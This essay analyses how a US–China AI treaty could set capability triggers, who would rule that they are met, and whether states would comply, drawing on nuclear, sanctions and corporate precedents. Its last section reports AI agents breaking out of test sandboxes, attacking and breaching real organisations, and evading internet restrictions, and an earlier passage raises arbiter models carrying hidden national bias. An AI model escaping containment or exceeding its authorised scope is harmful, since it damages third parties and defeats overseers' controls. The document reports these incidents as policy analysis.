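States have plenty of time to race towards a threshold that is years away. Suppose two states are level, and whichever leads when the freeze begins gains 40 while the other loses 40. Either can secure the lead by spending an extra 15, unless the other does the same.

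If only one of them spends the money, it gains 25 and the other loses 40. If both do, they stay level and each loses 15. Each state is better off spending, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Racing also brings the milestone forward, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. If it raised the growth of training compute from fourfold to sixfold a year, developers would reach a threshold of 100 times the compute of the largest current training run about nine months earlier.

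This objection is strong, but it covers only the extra racing that the agreement causes. The United States and China are already competing, and a coming freeze may also discourage some investment, because a company has less reason to build a data centre for training if it may soon have to stop. That effect is probably strongest while the threshold is far off. When the threshold is close and the contenders are nearly level, the reward for being ahead is likely to matter more.

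#### Notice before large runs

The parties could require developers to announce large training runs. If a developer gave three months' notice and training took 100 days, a rival would have more than six months' warning. That would prevent a surprise freeze, but the rival might spend the time hurrying to catch up.

Notice would be more effective if the restrictions began when a developer announced a training run that would cross the threshold, because nobody could then obtain the stronger model before they took effect. However, a state could restrict its rival just by announcing a run, much as Nauru triggered the deadline with a request. Drafters could discourage this by restricting only the announcing state for the first few months.

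#### Several indicators

Using several indicators makes manipulation harder in one direction and can make it easier in the other. Suppose holding down three indicators would cost a state 20, 30 and 70, and pushing them over their thresholds early would cost it 10, 40 and 60.

| Indicators that must cross | Cost of holding the trigger back | Cost of setting it off early |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 120 | 10 |
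| Any two | 50 | 50 |
| All three | 20 | 110 |

In the pure bet, the late-expecting state will hold the trigger back unless doing so costs more than 100, and the early-expecting state will set it off unless doing so costs more than 60. None of the three rules deters both states. Requiring two indicators makes the costs equal, as Eliaz and Spiegler's result favours, but a cost of 50 deters neither state. To deter both, the parties would have to make manipulation more costly or the restrictions less severe.

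#### Restrictions that tighten in steps

Introducing restrictions in stages reduces the amount at stake in each one. The parties could divide the halt into four stages, each with its own threshold. At each stage, the late-expecting state would lose 25 and the early-expecting state would gain 15. If a state had to spend 50 to manipulate a stage under the two-indicator rule, neither would gain by manipulating a single one. Stages could also stop the race, because if a lead at each stage is worth 10 instead of 40, neither state gains by spending 15 to get it.

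These results assume that each threshold takes a separate effort. If a single round of spending secured the lead at all four stages, it would again be worth 40. A developer that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the others, so it avoids the whole loss of 100. It will stop holding back only if the losses from holding back keep growing as other developers advance.

Progress may also be too fast for steps to work. In 2026, ARC-AGI-3 scores would have passed thresholds of 15, 30, 45 and 60 percent in about six months. The state with the shorter timeline, which fears the danger most, would also get only mild restrictions at first. Steps therefore suit a state worried about gradual harm better than one that expects a sudden jump.

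#### One crossing binds everyone

If the restrictions applied only to the state whose model crossed the threshold, the leader would have to stop while the follower kept building, so the leader would have a strong reason to stay just under the threshold. A rule that binds every party as soon as any party's model crosses removes that reason. It also makes delay pointless for a state that doesn't control the leading laboratories, since it could spend heavily to hold back its own developers and still face the restrictions when a rival's model crossed.

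But this rule lets the leading state choose when the restrictions begin. If it wants them, it can cross the milestone when its lead is greatest and keep the other states behind it. Drafters could reduce what the leader gains by requiring it to shelve the model that crossed the milestone. It would still keep any lead its earlier models gave it and what its engineers had learned from building the new one.

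The rule also can't bind developers outside the agreement. A company could move its largest training runs to a country that hadn't signed, much as The Metals Company turned to American permits for seabed mining. If the parties counted only their own models, the trigger might never fire, even while the most capable AI was being built elsewhere. Counting all models would let an outsider trigger restrictions on the parties while it kept building.

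## Who decides that the trigger has been met

A state can avoid the restrictions without tampering with the indicator if it can block the determination that the trigger has been met. Suppose a model scores above the threshold and the early-expecting state says so, but the late-expecting state disputes the score. If the agreement requires both to agree, the restrictions don't take effect. The late-expecting state keeps what it received at signing and continues its AI projects, so in a pure bet it wins from deadlock. Requiring it to return the payment wouldn't help much, because a state that received 20 and faces a loss of 100 would gladly give the 20 back.

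Drafters therefore have to settle who can block a ruling and what happens if nobody rules. The table gives the usual answers.

| Judge | Who can block a determination | What happens in a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Published number, no discretion | The publisher, by withholding or discontinuing the number | Restrictions don't start |
| Neutral calculating agent | Whoever supplies the data | Restrictions wait for the data |
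| Expert panel | Enough members to deny it a majority, or a state that holds up appointments | Restrictions don't start |
| Vote of the parties | Any party with a veto, or a large enough minority | Restrictions don't start, unless the text requires a vote to stop them |
| Any single party | Nobody | No deadlock, but the others may refuse to accept the ruling |
| AI arbiter | Whoever controls the model or the evidence it receives | The deal lapses, if the parties allow the model to abstain |

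A trigger tied to a published number works only while somebody keeps publishing it, though it may look safest because there is nobody to lobby. Banks and borrowers tied trillions of dollars of contracts to LIBOR, an interest rate that banks reported, and regulators phased it out after a manipulation scandal. Many of the contracts had no workable substitute rate, so in 2022 the US Congress passed a law to supply one. Two rival states have no legislature above them to supply a substitute, and AI benchmarks don't last nearly as long as LIBOR did.

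A calculating agent applies a fixed formula to other people's data. It has little to decide, which makes it acceptable to both sides, but it cannot correct a formula that turns out to be wrong. MacAskill's plan relies on an expert panel because a panel can make that correction. Since the panel exercises judgement, each government will care a great deal about who sits on it.

### Seven members, four votes or five

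Suppose two states each name three members of a panel and the seventh member is neutral. If the governments disagree and their members vote as they wish, the neutral member decides when a ruling requires four votes. If it requires five, either state's three members can block it, so the state that expects the milestone later can veto a finding that the milestone has been reached.

National members may be more independent than that. Suppose each one votes against the evidence 80 percent of the time when it hurts the government that appointed them, and otherwise always follows the evidence. They decide separately, and the neutral member is right 90 percent of the time. The last two columns apply these assumptions to the pure bet. The early-expecting state gives the milestone a 60 percent chance and the late-expecting state gives it 10 percent, and the early-expecting state values the restrictions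 only if AI has actually reached the milestone.

| Votes needed to start the restrictions | They start when they should | They start when they shouldn't | Highest offer | Lowest acceptable payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 95% | 5% | 34.2 | 14.1 |
| Five | 45% | 0% | 16.2 | 4.5 |

A deal is possible under either rule, but the terms are very different. With five votes required, the state that expects the milestone sooner offers less, and the restrictions it gets fail to start more than half the time. If the national members voted as their governments instructed, the restrictions would never start under the five-vote rule, and that state would offer nothing. The four-vote rule would still start them nine times in ten.

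The parties could also reverse the default, so that a score above the threshold starts the restrictions unless the panel votes to cancel them. If cancelling takes five votes, the veto passes to the state that expects the milestone earlier, and the panel cancels only 45 percent of false alarms. If four votes are enough and all seven members vote, the default makes no difference because one side always has a majority.

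If the neutral member's seat is empty, a panel split three against three can't reach the four votes it needs for a decision, so a state that expects to lose has good reason to reject every candidate. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. To prevent this, drafters can name the neutral member and several substitutes at signing, or let an outsider fill the vacancy. Many treaties give that task to the president of the International Court of Justice, although the United States and China have both been reluctant to hand decisions to international courts.

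### OpenAI, Microsoft and the declaration of AGI

The best-known contract to depend on an AI milestone was between two companies, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI licensed only pre-AGI technology to it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that this definition is rather vague for a contract.

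At first, OpenAI's own six-member board was to decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover such a system, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from its own board's ruling. The board governed a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, not to investors, but Microsoft still had to trust it not to declare AGI early.

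According to Willison, The Information reported a more concrete definition in December 2024: under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft because the investors' returns came before the cut-off. The definition had little to do with what most people mean by AGI, and the parties could still dispute whether a system was "capable of generating" those profits.

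Microsoft also tried to get rid of the clause by withholding approval of OpenAI's corporate restructuring in June 2025, according to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced a compromise in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.

Under those terms, OpenAI could prevent a determination by never declaring AGI, and the panel could prevent one by refusing to verify the declaration. Microsoft could not start the process. The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel or how its members would vote. The commentator Siegler noticed the first omission at once.

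The companies had also made the ruling matter less. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came sooner, so a deadlock could extend them by only a few years. A deadlock could affect the revenue share more, since OpenAI would pay it until the panel verified AGI and gave no end date in case the panel never did.

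In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they dropped both two months later. Under the amended agreement, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's April announcement (2026). Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) described the same payment terms as binding at the end of October.

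The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) cites a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who said the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty" and no longer feared that OpenAI would trigger the clause. The clause was only one reason for the new deal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the talks began over OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might break their contract.

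Still, two companies with a common legal language, courts to appeal to and a shared interest in OpenAI's success changed the judge once, then chose fixed dates over any judge. Neither ever published a ruling by the panel, so the case doesn't show how well such a panel would decide. It does suggest that the side exposed to the ruling will give something up to escape it as the milestone gets closer. Two states could make a similar deal, but any other countries their agreement protected would lose that protection without having a say.

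### The Iran sanctions that returned without a vote

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a trigger that nobody could block. Resolution 2231, in which the UN Security Council endorsed the deal, suspended earlier sanctions. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed Iran was significantly failing to keep its commitments. The sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to keep them suspended. Since the United States, Britain and France could each veto that resolution, any of them could bring the sanctions back without a court or panel finding that Iran had broken the deal.

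Diplomats call this the snapback. It got around a Russian or Chinese veto by reversing the default, but left open who counted as a participant and whether a notification was valid.

#### The American attempt in 2020

The United States left the deal in 2018 and notified the Council under the snapback on 20 August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members objected, and the president of the Council said he could take no further action without a consensus. When the thirty days ended, the United States declared that the sanctions were back in force. Most other governments carried on as if nothing had changed, and the UN secretary-general said he would not act because the legal position was uncertain.

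The Security Council never voted on whether the United States had standing, so Iran's mission to the UN went too far when it later claimed that the Council had confirmed in 2020 that the US had none. Council members made the US notification ineffective by declining to act on it, which is harder to appeal against than a formal ruling.

#### The European one in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal, so they had a better claim. They sent their notification on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. On 19 September it got four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra 2025, UN News), with nine members against and two abstaining (United Nations, *10,001st Meeting*). The sanctions returned on 27 September without another decision, through a mechanism that "cannot be blocked" (Arms Control Association,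 *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

Iran, China and Russia did not accept the outcome. According to the research organisation Security Council Report (2025), they objected that the Europeans had sided with Washington after it left the deal, had kept some national sanctions on Iran and had skipped the agreed steps for resolving disputes. In their *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025), the three governments called the notification "legally and procedurally flawed", and they repeated this in another letter on 30 October. Russia also says that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the subject has left the Council's agenda, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

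China and Russia could not prevent the sanctions from formally returning, but they were able to block much of the oversight that was supposed to follow. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that the committee overseeing the sanctions had not met in the year since the Council re-established it. China and Russia also rejected eight candidates for the committee's panel of experts, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate, although eleven Council members voted for it. The panel had existed for a year without any members, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

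Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. That may be legally right, but a company in a country that disagrees is unlikely to feel bound by them.

An AI agreement could copy the reversed default and run into the same trouble. If a positive test started the restrictions automatically but inspections needed a new vote, the state that expects the milestone later would block the inspectors. To prevent this, the parties would have to appoint the inspectors, fund them and give them access at signing. They would also have to define who may notify, and what happens to a state's right to do so if that state stops complying with the agreement.

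The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has 35 member states and no vetoes. In September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, with China and Russia among the three opposed. Arab News quotes an American envoy saying that Iran had given the agency no information on the status of its declared nuclear material and had denied it access. The board could therefore rule on Iran's refusal to cooperate without knowing where the material was. Enforcement then passed to the Security Council, where China and Russia do have vetoes.

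### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried to remove discretion altogether. In 2017, after the slow response to Ebola in West Africa, it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts that pass on the same risk. Investors earned high interest, but if an outbreak met numerical conditions, some or all of their money would go to poor countries.

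For a coronavirus, at least twelve weeks had to pass after the outbreak began. Deaths had to reach set levels in more than one country, and cases in the poorest countries had to be growing fast enough. AIR Worldwide, a firm that models disasters, used World Health Organization figures to check whether the conditions were met, and it could not waive any of them, even in an obvious emergency.

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020 and called it a pandemic on 11 March. In early April AIR found that cases in the poorest countries were not yet growing fast enough to meet the formula's threshold. On 17 April it found that all the conditions were met, and investors lost $195.84 million. Sixty-four countries shared the money, receiving about $3 million on average.

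Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had argued in 2019 that the bonds paid out only once an outbreak was already large, when early money would do far more good. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without triggering the bonds, mostly because too few died in a second country. Low figures could also reflect a lack of testing, so the countries least able to count cases might wait longest for money. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue of the bonds.

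The design worked in one respect. Investors lost their money once the agent, AIR, ruled that the trigger had been met, and no court case delayed the payment. Two hostile states might value that, since nobody had to agree that the pandemic was serious. But the money had been in an account since the bonds were sold, so AIR did not have to persuade anyone to hand it over. An agent ruling on an AI trigger would have no such account to draw on.

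Its delay would probably do more harm, too. If time horizons double every four months, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 64 hours during a twelve-week wait, compared with about 47 hours during the snapback's thirty days. A waiting period does screen out brief errors, so drafters could require a pause in the largest training runs while the agent checks. If it was a false alarm, the pause would end, and the late-expecting state would have lost a month instead of the full 100.

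Pandemic statistics also come from health ministries that gain little from hiding an outbreak to influence the bonds. In an AI agreement, the agent would depend on data from laboratories whose governments might lose a great deal by reporting honestly.

### Japan's refusal to answer in 1938

In the Second London Naval Treaty of March 1936, Britain, the United States and France limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had walked out of the conference in January and might build whatever it liked in secret, so the signatories included relaxation conditions under which these limits could be loosened.

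The 1936 London Naval Treaty set a deadline for agreeing to its limit on battleship guns. If any power that had signed the earlier Washington treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. Japan did not accept it, and the limit rose. The parties could tell that the condition had been met without knowing what guns Japanese ships carried.

Article 25 allowed a signatory to exceed the tonnage limits if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them. The signatory could judge for itself how far its security required it to go, but it had to notify the others and consult them. This trigger was harder to establish because it required an actual ship or authorisation, and Japan was hiding its programme.

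On 5 February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building beyond the limits and would not do so before 1943 without telling them. They asked for an answer by 20 February and warned that without one they would have to assume that the reports of larger ships were true. Japan refused on 12 February, objecting that its refusal to share information did not prove it was planning such ships.

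The three governments treated Japan's refusal as enough reason to depart from the limit. They gave notice on 31 March that they would do so, and on 30 June they signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They were right that Japan was exceeding the old limit, but they underestimated by how much. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of roughly 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937.

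If a government refused to let testers into a laboratory by a set deadline, the agreement could treat the threshold as crossed. This rule would suit AI because a state can hide an unreleased model more easily than it can hide a battleship. A state that expected the threshold to be crossed late could then no longer block a ruling by withholding evidence.

But the 1936 signatories had an easier task, because they only had to release themselves from a limit and could do so whether or not Japan agreed. An AI trigger would impose restrictions on everyone, including the state that had just refused to cooperate and might keep refusing.

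Under this rule, a state that expects the milestone early and wants the restrictions could also set off the trigger easily, by barring the testers from its own laboratory and letting the deadline pass. Drafters could prevent this by counting a refusal only if it comes from the state that received compensation at signing. A refusal by the other state could lead to restrictions on that state alone. The compensated state might still have honest reasons to refuse, such as fear of espionage, so it would want to be able to answer through a neutral inspector.

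### Asking an AI to rule

A model could in principle replace the panel. Forethought describes how this might work for two people who bet on a question that nobody can settle yet, such as whether moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) is correct. They choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, and agree in advance on the wording of the question and the date for asking it. The model has to pass agreed tests of fairness, openness and rigour. Its answer then either decides the bet for one side or nullifies the deal.

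An AI arbiter has no friendships with the parties. Its biases may be easier to study than a person's, and it may already have a record of answering many similar questions fairly. Forethought admits that the parties would have to negotiate which model and prompt to use, but thinks they could agree while the answer is still unknown.

Deciding whether AI has crossed a threshold looks easier than deciding whether morality is objective, because the question is narrower. An AI arbiter could read thousands of pages of logs and test transcripts within hours, decide whether a model had cheated under the agreed rules, and explain its reasoning to both sides. Before signing, governments could test it on hundreds of invented disputes and check how often its answer changed when someone reworded the question or swapped the names of the two countries.

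Choosing the model would be a serious obstacle, though. Nearly all the strongest models come from American or Chinese companies, which would be subject to the restrictions. A developer could train a model to favour its own country in ways that tests might miss. Using a model with public weights would help a little, since each government could run an identical copy and confirm the output, but every copy would have the same hidden bias.

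Parties would also have to choose between a model fixed at signing and a newer one. They could study a fixed model for years, but by the time of a dispute it may be much weaker than the systems whose behaviour it has to assess, and a stronger system might produce records designed to mislead it. If they agree to use the best model available when a dispute arises, they cannot test it beforehand.

An AI arbiter also depends on the evidence it gets, since it cannot inspect a data centre or find a project that a government has left out of its files. Letting it nullify the deal is a sensible safeguard between friends, but in a pure bet this would favour the state that expects the milestone later, because that state could submit confusing evidence until the arbiter nullified the deal. And as Forethought notes, great powers have nobody more powerful to enforce their agreements, whereas two people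 could go to court if one refused to pay.

For now, AI seems more useful as an assistant to a human panel than as the arbiter. It could flag suspicious test runs or draft a ruling, while the panel members who signed the ruling would remain answerable to their governments.

### Existing bodies that might do it

None of today's bodies combines Chinese and American membership, access to unreleased models and acceptance by both governments.

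The network of AI safety institutes comes closest to having the expertise to judge whether the trigger has been met. Scholefield and colleagues chose this kind of judge for their treaty. The network's members have tested leading models together, sometimes before release, but only with the companies' permission. None can order a laboratory in another country to open its files. China is not a member, and it would have little reason to let a group made up largely of American partners rule against it. The United States might trust the members more, but Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" and would be unlikely to accept a binding ruling from them either.

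Even if the network agreed to decide, it might decline to rule on whether a risk was "unacceptable". Given the UK institute's warning about certifying safety, the institutes would probably be more comfortable ruling on whether a score exceeds a threshold.

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members, who include Americans and Chinese, serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can come from any one country. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States against. The panel summarises existing research on non-military AI without recommending particular policies. It has no inspectors and no right to see unreleased models. It would need a new mandate to decide whether a trigger has been met, and the United States opposed the modest mandate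 it has now.

| Body | Membership | Access to unreleased models | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | United States and partners, without China | Some, by agreement with companies | Takes part, but a binding role looks unlikely | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel | Forty individuals, including Americans and Chinese | None | Voted against | Voted in favour |
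| Private testers such as METR | American nonprofit staff | Some, by agreement with companies | No formal role | No formal role |
| A joint US–Chinese commission | Equal numbers from each | Whatever the two governments grant | Possible | Possible |

METR has probably looked more closely at the leading American laboratories than any foreign government has, but companies can refuse its terms. It could supply methods or train inspectors. China would presumably want its own testers to repeat the work, but American companies might not give those testers the access that produces METR's most useful evidence.

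A joint commission is the only option in the table that both governments might accept, because neither would have to submit to outsiders. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, to discuss compliance with their arms-control treaties. It gave them a private place to raise complaints, but it could not rule against either side. When the two disagreed, each decided for itself what to do. The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi announced could grow into a similar commission, but it too would start without the power to rule against either government.

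Adding one neutral member would turn such a commission into the seven-member panel with a four-vote rule. Singapore's institute might supply that person, since it helped lead the network's first joint exercise and Singapore has good relations with both China and the United States. Beijing could object that Singapore belongs to the American-led network, and Washington could object that one foreigner would decide whether American companies had to stop. These objections are serious, but they would be weaker if the agreement left the neutral member little to decide. Inspectors from both countries would collect the evidence, and a formula fixed at signing would turn it into a score. The panel would rule only on disputes about whether the inspectors had followed the rules. If the panel did not rule within thirty days, the score would stand.

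## Whether the losing side keeps its word after the trigger

When the trigger fires, the state that expected the milestone to come later learns that it has lost the bet, at the moment when AI is most valuable. In a pure bet, it received its benefit at signing, so it gains nothing more by complying. Whether it complies then depends on what it would lose by refusing, unless the event has also changed its view of the danger.

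### What the two states can still agree on

In the pure bet, the state that expected the milestone to come late loses 100 from the restrictions, while its rival gains only 60. Once the trigger has fired, the two states no longer disagree about the odds, so no payment can satisfy both, and only a penalty can make the losing state comply.

The expected penalty has to exceed the 100 that the state saves by carrying on, so if its rival would detect a breach 80 percent of the time, the penalty itself must exceed 125. The rival must also be willing to impose it. A rival that would lose 25 by imposing sanctions, and would get the benefit of 60 only if they worked, would impose them only if it put their chance of success above about 42 percent.

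A strong penalty might still not lead to restraint, because both states would do better by cancelling the agreement. The late-expecting state could offer 80 for its release. It would then lose 80 instead of 100, and its rival would gain 80 instead of 60. Any price between 60 and 100 would leave both better off. The penalty still matters, because a state that would lose only 30 by breaking its promise won't pay more than 30 to get out of it. If the two states agreed on a price, they would settle their bet in money and go on building AI, and other countries that had counted on the restrictions would get nothing.

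A deal is more likely to hold if it produces a joint gain. Suppose the restrictions are worth 100 to one state and cost the other 60. Any payment between 60 and 100 then leaves both states better off than dropping the restrictions would. The state that gives up its projects needs no threat to make it comply, as long as it trusts its rival to keep paying.

### The commitment problem

Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why two states fight when some settlement would leave both better off than war would. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit to a settlement it will later want to break.

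Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 in each of the next two years. War costs each of them 10, and the winner keeps the territory for the rest of the period. One state is in decline, with a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 percent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 130 to it on average (70 percent of 200, minus 10). If it waits, its rival needs to leave it only 10 next year, which is what it could expect from fighting then. Even if the rival handed over the whole 100 this year, the declining state would end up with only 110, so it fights. Both would prefer a peaceful division that gave the declining state 140 over the two years, but at least 40 of that would have to come in the second year, when the stronger rival would have no reason to give more than 10.

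Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) attributes many such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, it could count on 50 next year, and its rival could easily offer enough to keep the peace.

Speed matters in the same way after an AI trigger. If a few months of forbidden development brought only a modest advantage, the other state could detect the breach and respond, but if they brought a decisive lead, the penalty would come too late. Forethought argues that reputational damage and sanctions don't deter a state that expects to dominate everyone who might impose them. If a state that expects the milestone early foresees this, it might sabotage its rival's data centres before the rival pulls ahead.

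Forethought suggests splitting one large promise into many small ones. Both states would grow in step and retaliate against small breaches. This can work if each can see the other's capabilities, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly limited defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable and had less to gain by cheating. Nobody knows whether advanced AI would allow such a balance.

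### Whether losing changes the state's mind

A state might also comply because the trigger has persuaded it that the danger is real. The cost of 100 is a net figure, which could be 130 in lost benefits from AI minus 30 for the safety that restraint on both sides brings. If the state now valued that safety at 80, its net cost would fall to 50. Its rival would pay up to 60, so the pure bet would become a deal with a joint gain. If the state valued the safety at more than 130, it would want the restrictions even without payment.

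Finke expects beliefs about AI risk to converge as the risks become more apparent, and sees a precedent in nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Such fear helped persuade states to accept international inspections they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or intrusive.

A trigger shows only that AI has become more capable. A government could accept that it was wrong about the date and still think the danger exaggerated. The same event would also show it how much AI is worth. For example, if the benefits lost by complying rose from 130 to 180 while the value of safety rose from 30 to 80, the net cost of complying would still be 100. An accident or attack at about the same time would probably do more to change a government's mind than a test score.

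### What AI companies did at their own thresholds

No state has yet faced an AI trigger, so the nearest evidence comes from companies that made if-then commitments.

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised to adopt stricter safeguards when its models crossed certain capability thresholds, and to pause if it could not do so in time. It acted when the burden was moderate. In May 2025 it switched on its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, even though it was not certain that its model had crossed the threshold. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said that it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost.

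Other parts of the policy had weakened earlier. In an October 2024 review, kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety buffer Karnofsky had cited. It then dropped the fixed buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its next threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that no longer contains the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new version has a single, higher threshold for AI research, which is a model that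 could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

The timing doesn't prove that the approaching threshold caused the change, and Anthropic gives other reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would create agreement about the risk, but the results were too ambiguous to persuade outsiders. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, which didn't establish whether the risk was low or high. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, stronger models were available. Governments were also prioritising competitiveness, and some of the later requirements were impossible for any company to meet alone. The research organisation RAND said the highest level of protection for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

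The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore provides for a delay in two situations. If Anthropic had, or would soon have, a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If every competitor that had, or would soon have, such a model could show that it had contained the risk, Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

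Williams and Freund add that the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, and that the pledge always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They worry that it is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

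#### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. It accepted extra safeguards without proof that the model had reached that level, much as Anthropic had done the year before.

The next level, "Critical", was a harder test of the framework. According to Karnofsky, the original version let OpenAI continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below after safeguards, and deploy it only if it scored "medium" or below. An April 2025 revision softened this, so that OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model only until it had specified adequate safeguards.

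On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI had paused internal work on the model that did not meet the company's strengthened controls. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers was to get the full capabilities.

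Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on how much those safeguards reduced the risk, which OpenAI itself judged. Axios reported in August that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules, so different wording may have applied by September. The prospect of crossing the threshold delayed some internal work and limited who could use the full model, but it did not prevent the release.

#### Pauses without a threshold

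Accidents led to broader pauses. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around internet restrictions. OpenAI then said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models when tools were involved, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

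Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

No threshold or accident triggered Anthropic's next delay. In November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out the company's new precautions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic postponed the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no incident had prompted this and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to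 safety work. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Investors did not seem to mind, since the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

These companies were therefore willing to stop for weeks when they chose when and for how long, but they have given much less evidence that they would stop indefinitely if a rule written years earlier required it.

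#### Why companies are an imperfect guide to states

Anthropic received nothing in exchange for its pledge, not even a promise of restraint from its competitors. A state in a treaty would get its rival's restraint and could lose it by cheating. A treaty with good verification would also remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would favour slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

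In other ways, states are harder than companies to hold to a promise. A company has to obey courts and regulators, and its employees can quit or complain in public. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law that would let regulators block training they considered too dangerous. No regulator can do that to the United States or China. A government can classify a breach as a military secret, and it may see falling behind as a threat to its survival, whereas a company that falls behind mostly loses money.

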